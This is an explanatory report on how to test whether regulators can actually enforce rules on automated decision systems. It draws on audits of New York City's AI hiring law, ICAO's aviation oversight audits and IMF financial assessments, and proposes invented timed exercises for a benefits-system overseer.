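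Researchers and journalists can make test complaints and count published penalties without anyone's permission. The other tests require access to case files or running systems, so a public auditor or the overseer usually has to arrange them.

### New York City's hiring law

The best-documented case is New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023. It covers software that makes or heavily influences hiring or promotion decisions. An employer that uses such software in the city must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that the software will assess them.

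The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though doing so may break others.

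Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, puts the maximum at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 a day for one continuing violation. The law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job advert or per applicant, so the most a large employer could be fined is unknown.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was responsible for enforcement. Mayuga (2025), then its commissioner, told a council committee in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for enforcement. She said it had received few complaints and took an "education-first approach".

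### Three test calls in four went astray

The New York State Comptroller, whose office also audits city agencies, published an audit of this enforcement in December 2025, covering July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the auditors interviewed staff at three city agencies, read the department's procedures, tested its complaint system and repeated one of its compliance reviews. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells the bias audits the law requires, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but law firms give much the same account.

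To test the complaint system, auditors called 311, the city's general helpline, about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Operators often sent callers to other agencies, and told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Most of the calls did not appear in the system as complaints about hiring tools.

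This undermines the department's main evidence that the law was working, because a low number of complaints is reassuring only if complaints get through. If real callers fared no better than the auditors, the department missed three phone complaints for every one it received. But even with those added, the total would be small, so lost calls probably explain only part of the low number. Many applicants never learn that software rejected them, and those who suspect it may not know that a law exists.

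### One problem found, or seventeen

The auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies, which had found one problem. They found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the bias audits, the independence of those who carried them out, the data used and how the companies published the results.

The two figures are only a rough measure of how much the department missed, because the 17 were potential breaches that nobody had fully investigated, and several may have involved the same company. Even if half of them turned out not to be breaches, the department would still have missed most of those that were.

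The choice of companies is a bigger weakness. The department took the names from lists compiled at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all 32 companies had published a bias audit. It therefore checked only employers that had at least tried to comply, and couldn't have found any that used a hiring tool and published nothing.

The department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for judging possible violations and an arrangement to get technical help from the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that the department used neither in its review. A written procedure is therefore weaker evidence of an overseer's readiness to act than it seems, and a tester should ask to see completed copies of such workbooks.

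Repeating an inspection can also give a rough idea of what both teams missed, provided that they work separately:

estimated total = faults found by team A × faults found by team B ÷ faults found by both

If one team finds 12 faults, another finds 18, and 9 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 18 ÷ 9 = 24. Together the teams found 21, so about three remain unfound. This is usually an underestimate, because faults that are hard for one team to find tend to be hard for the other too.

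### What the department refused to do

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to clarify how to complain, train staff across divisions, track each complaint to its outcome, check that employers renew their bias audits every year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

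Timko and Schmidt list three things that it declined to do:

- research why it received so few complaints
- set up a process for finding likely breaches without waiting for complaints
- fully investigate the potential violations that the auditors had found

The last of these may be the recommendation the department accepted in part, since it said it might review selected cases. The refusals matter more than their number suggests, because the rejected recommendations were meant to find employers that don't tell applicants that a tool assessed them or that they can complain. Better call routing helps applicants who already know this, but it does not find those employers.

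It is less clear whether the department lacked the power to look for breaches. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives it no proactive investigatory powers, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. Both readings may be right if the hiring law does not address proactive investigation and the department's general powers allow it. In any case, the department can read companies' websites without a subpoena.

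### Why a missing audit may be lawful

Interpreting a count of enforcement actions requires an estimate of how many organisations are breaking the law, which is very hard to make for Local Law 144.

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, with a limit of 30 minutes each. They and the researchers found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

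The 95 per cent of these employers with a missing document were not necessarily all breaking the law. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider can't tell whether an employer is in breach or exempt. They gave seven possible reasons for a missing document.

| Why nothing is visible | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
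| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, for the notice |
| It posted the document somewhere obscure | Possibly, since the summary must be conspicuous |

The third reason matters a great deal. Under the department's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40 per cent and the interview and experience 30 per cent each needs an audit, but one that weights the score at 34 per cent and the interview at 35 per cent does not,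 and applicants could not see the difference. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

If 50 of 1,000 employers post an audit and 100 of the 1,000 use a covered tool, half of those covered comply. If 600 use one, only about 8 per cent comply. The public evidence is identical in both cases, so the same handful of penalties could be a reasonable response or almost no response.

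Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. An audit that shows a low ratio could help an applicant sue, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports the researchers' view that lawyers may consider breaking Local Law 144 safer than publishing such evidence. Some auditors told another research team that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

The city could settle the matter by requiring a random sample of employers to say which tools they use and how they weight the results. It could also change the law so that an employer claiming an exemption has to file a short statement of its reasons. An employer that relied on an exemption without filing would then be in breach, and inspectors could check whether the statements were true. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to notify candidates and name the tool but does not require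 a bias audit, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). It applies where the tool's output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, and employers again judge for themselves whether it is.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every bias audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. More than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, but much of that software may fall outside the law.

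In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. *Null Compliance* had found only nine such ratios among 386. The two results are closer than they look, because each audit contains many ratios and the later study counted an audit if even one of them was low.

Missing data make even the good ratios doubtful. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or ethnicity, and in several they outnumbered those who had. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated what would happen if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

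lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

If the earlier example also included 50 applicants of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 27 per cent (40 ÷ 150), if none of the 50 were selected, to 60 per cent (90 ÷ 150), if all were. With the men's rate still at 50 per cent, the impact ratio would be between 0.53 and 1.2. On the same kind of assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme, 70 per cent of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28 per cent when they spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

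Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law permits "test data" when an employer has too little history, and in at least one case the auditor generated the scores at random. Such an audit can satisfy a checklist without revealing anything about the tool. An overseer that only counts published audits would record it as a success, so a tester has to read a sample of them too.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote. They recommend that employers submit every audit to the agency and that the agency publish them all in one place. These steps would have saved the researchers most of their searching and stopped employers from quietly replacing old audits with new ones, but they would not reveal which other employers should have filed.

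### The department a year later

The department has since gained a new commissioner and more resources. WilmerHale reports that Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026, and that the mayor has given the department more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. The department's priorities include algorithmic decision-making, and the firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

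More staff should make inspections easier, but only another round of test calls would show whether complaints now arrive. The Comptroller's office does follow up on its audits. In 2023 it found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance across the city's agencies. Its follow-up three years later found progress but still no complete inventory of the AI tools the city uses, according to City & State (2026).

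### Hotlines and closed files

Auditors can test any public service by contacting it as a user would. CNHI, a US newspaper group, reports that the Comptroller's auditors made 25 calls and sent 20 texts and 20 web messages to a state hotline for victims of domestic violence. One call in five never reached a person, and 15 per cent of the texts got no answer. Testing each channel separately was worthwhile because a victim who can't speak safely may depend on the text line.

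The wording of a test complaint affects the result. Few rejected applicants would use the phrase "automated employment decision tool". They are more likely to say that a computer turned them down, and test scripts should use similar wording so that operators can't pass just by learning one phrase.

A test complaint normally stops once it reaches the right team, because officials shouldn't have to spend weeks investigating an invented employer. To see how complaints are handled after that point, auditors trace real cases. They draw a sample from the complaint register and check each file for the evidence, the decision, the order and proof that the operator obeyed it. Gordon (2024), in *Audit*, reports that auditors examined 306 of the 2,236 housing discrimination complaints that New York State's human rights division had received over four and a half years. The auditors alleged that officials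 had failed to examine claims properly, lost files and let investigations drag on.

The complaint register needs checking against call records, because a sample of closed cases can't include calls that nobody recorded as complaints, like most of the test calls in New York City. The department there had also not followed up to confirm that companies had fixed problems, which only tracing closed cases would reveal.

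### How ICAO audits aviation regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has tested national aviation regulators since 1999. It audits the state's system of oversight, not the airlines. Its auditors work through a standard list of questions, which numbered 790 in the edition used from 2022 to 2024, and the score is simple:

effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

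ICAO marks a question as unsatisfactory if the state can't produce enough evidence, whereas researchers in New York can't draw any conclusion from a missing document. ICAO will check some corrections to laws and procedures remotely, but it has to visit to check practical matters.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* compares the scores of 159 states on each of eight "critical elements" over ten years.

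| Element of oversight | Average in 2014 (%) | Average in 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Authorities and their resources | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and approval | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolving safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 |

States are far more likely to have the necessary laws than to resolve the problems their inspectors find. The gap between legislation (first row) and resolving safety issues (last row) widened from 19 points to 21 over the decade. In west and central Africa it was 47 points in 2024, with 83 per cent for legislation and 36 per cent for resolving safety issues. States have found it easier to pass laws and train staff than to get faults fixed, and an AI regulator that is still recruiting should expect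 the same.

The overall average at the end of 2024 was 68.67 per cent, but an ICAO (2025) paper for member states gives 67.71 per cent without explaining the difference. FBC News' *Fiji tops global aviation safety* (2026) gives an average of 70 per cent for January 2026.

States' scores change between audits. When ICAO compared states' latest audits with their previous ones, 50 states had improved, by an average of 21 points, and 39 had fallen, by an average of 15. A pass can therefore go out of date, and ICAO can't re-audit every state quickly. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) records 20 activities in 2025 and seven postponements. At that pace, it would take almost ten years to cover all 193 member states, even if each activity were a full audit of a different country. The programme's new deputy director wants to explore time limits on old results.

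Shorter visits can raise a score between full audits. Logistafrica's *Nigeria* reports that the country's score rose from 70.12 per cent in 2023 to 91.45 per cent after a mission in April 2026. Such missions check whether a state has corrected earlier failings, but do not re-examine everything it passed before. A higher score after one is therefore good evidence that the state has fixed those failings, but weaker evidence that nothing else has got worse.

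Every applicable question has the same weight, so ICAO's scores have the same averaging problem as scores for AI laws. ICAO partly compensates by publishing a separate score for the most urgent questions and by flagging "significant safety concerns" regardless of a state's average. Nine of these concerns remained open in six states at the end of 2024. ICAO also trains its auditors to distinguish a process that exists formally from one that people use.

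It is hard to say how much the audit programme has improved safety. Fatal accidents have fallen since it began, but aircraft and training also improved, and no comparable group of countries went without audits. ICAO itself credits a combination of causes.

### Assessing financial supervisors

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank have run a similar programme for finance, the Financial Sector Assessment Program, since 1999. They assess developing countries together, and the IMF assesses advanced economies alone. Their teams often compare a country's bank supervision with the Basel Core Principles, an international standard that covers the supervisor's independence, its powers to correct and punish, and its day-to-day methods. They give the country one of four grades on each principle, from compliant to non-compliant. Assessors are supposed to judge practice as well as law,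 so they interview supervisors and bankers and look at how the supervisor handled particular banks.

This kind of expert judgement can cover more than a list of yes-or-no questions, but two teams may grade the same country differently. It can also fail to foresee a crisis. In a 2006 assessment, the IMF called the outlook for Ireland's financial system positive, but two years later the government had to guarantee its banks' debts.

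Participation in the IMF's financial assessments was originally voluntary, and the United States did not complete one until 2010, after its own financial crisis. That year the IMF made the financial stability part mandatory for 25 major financial centres. ICAO has a milder version of this problem with its separate security audits. It received requests to postpone about 30 per cent of them between 2022 and 2024. Any testing programme for AI regulators would need a rule about who may postpone a test and for how long.

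After the 2008 financial crisis, José Viñals, Jonathan Fiechter and colleagues at the IMF argued in *The Making of Good Supervision* (2010) that a supervisor needs both the ability and the will to act. A supervisor may have much more of one than the other. Ability depends mostly on laws, staff and budgets, while will is much harder to assess from outside.

### Timing a data request and a shutdown

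A timed exercise directly measures the overseer's ability to obtain usable records. In the invented benefits case, the overseer might choose 100 case numbers at random on a Monday and ask the agency for the full log of each. The agency sends a file on Tuesday, but 12 records lack the software version. The complete set arrives on Thursday. The overseer should record a response time of three days rather than one, because the request is fulfilled only when its analysts can reconstruct all 100 decisions from the logs.

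Testing an order to stop a system needs more care, because a real shutdown could delay people's payments. The overseer can order the agency to switch off a copy of the system, or to return one local office to the previous version for an hour. Trading firms already test their kill functions every year, but those tests cover only the firm's own command to stop. This exercise also has to test how the overseer decides to stop the system and how its order reaches the agency.

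| Step in an invented exercise | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Obtain the signature of an official with authority | 26 hours |
| Reach the agency's duty manager | 2 hours |
| Reinstall the previous version | 20 minutes |
| Confirm the change with fresh data | 3 hours |

The total is a little over 31 hours. At a rate of 100 a day, about 130 people would be wrongly refused in that time, 108 of them while the order waited for a signature. Appointing a deputy who can sign at night might prevent most of these refusals, whereas buying faster software would prevent almost none.

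### A test plan for an invented overseer

A small inspectorate that oversees the benefits system and has every power it needs on paper might test those powers in its first year as follows.

| Power | Test | Time allowed | Pass mark | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive complaints | 30 test complaints by phone, web and letter | 2 working days | All 30 reach the right team | Scripts, recordings, complaint register |
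| Obtain data | Logs for 100 cases chosen at random | 2 working days | Analysts can reconstruct all 100 | Request, files, time of arrival |
| Inspect | Inspectors examine a copy of the system with 10 planted faults | 10 working days | They find at least 9 | Sealed list of faults, inspectors' notes |
| Escalate | A realistic warning on a Saturday night | 4 hours | Someone with authority makes a written decision | Messages, decision |
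| Order a change | One office returns to the previous version | 1 day | Fresh data confirm the change | Signed order, version log |
| Suspend | Staff decide 200 claims by hand while a copy is off | 1 day | They decide all 200, with no serious errors | Decisions, staff hours |
| Penalise | An outside lawyer attacks a mock case file | 20 working days | No defect that would lose an appeal | File, lawyer's opinion |
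| Verify a remedy | Trace 40 closed cases | 10 working days | At least 38 contain proof of a fix | Case numbers, proof |

The choice of pass marks should not be arbitrary. If the complaint system lost one complaint in ten, the chance that all 30 test complaints would arrive is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, so a clean result is good evidence that it loses fewer. With only ten test complaints, a system that lost one in ten would still pass about 35 per cent of the time. With planted faults, unlike a repeat inspection, the tester knows the right answer, but the faults resemble ones somebody has already thought of.

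A public auditor should run the tests, because an inspectorate that tests itself has an incentive to choose easy tests. The auditor sets the pass marks beforehand and chooses the dates without announcing them. One senior person at the agency and one at the inspectorate know that an exercise is under way and can stop it if a real emergency begins. The inspectorate then publishes the result for each power, including failures, and repeats any failed test within a few months.

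Not every test needs to be annual. Complaint calls take little staff time and could run every quarter, while deciding 200 claims by hand would occupy about 13 caseworkers for a day, at half an hour a claim. It is better to repeat such a labour-intensive test after a change of supplier or a reorganisation than on a fixed schedule.

### Pressure that an exercise cannot simulate

An operator has little to lose by cooperating in an exercise. In a real dispute, it may have revenue or its reputation to protect, and it can answer late, contest each request or go to court. Uber withheld its data from Los Angeles for most of a year while the city had a working data feed from other scooter companies. A timed exercise with one of those companies would have gone very well, but it would not have shown that the city would struggle to get Uber's data.

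Political pressure is even harder to reproduce in a test. A minister whose reform depends on a benefits system won't call about a mock order to suspend it, and the official who signs the order risks nothing. Testers can get some idea of how an overseer behaves under pressure by studying its last few contested cases. They can look for orders that staff drafted but nobody signed and investigations that stopped after a meeting with the operator, and they can check whether large companies were treated more leniently than small ones for similar breaches. Former staff may be willing to describe events that aren't recorded in the files.

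Evidence of how well enforcement powers work in practice goes out of date when an agency's leadership changes. Local Law 144 gave New York's department much the same powers under Mayuga as under Levine, and the main changes WilmerHale describes are in funding, staff and willingness to enforce the law. Another mayor could reverse all of these changes without amending the law.
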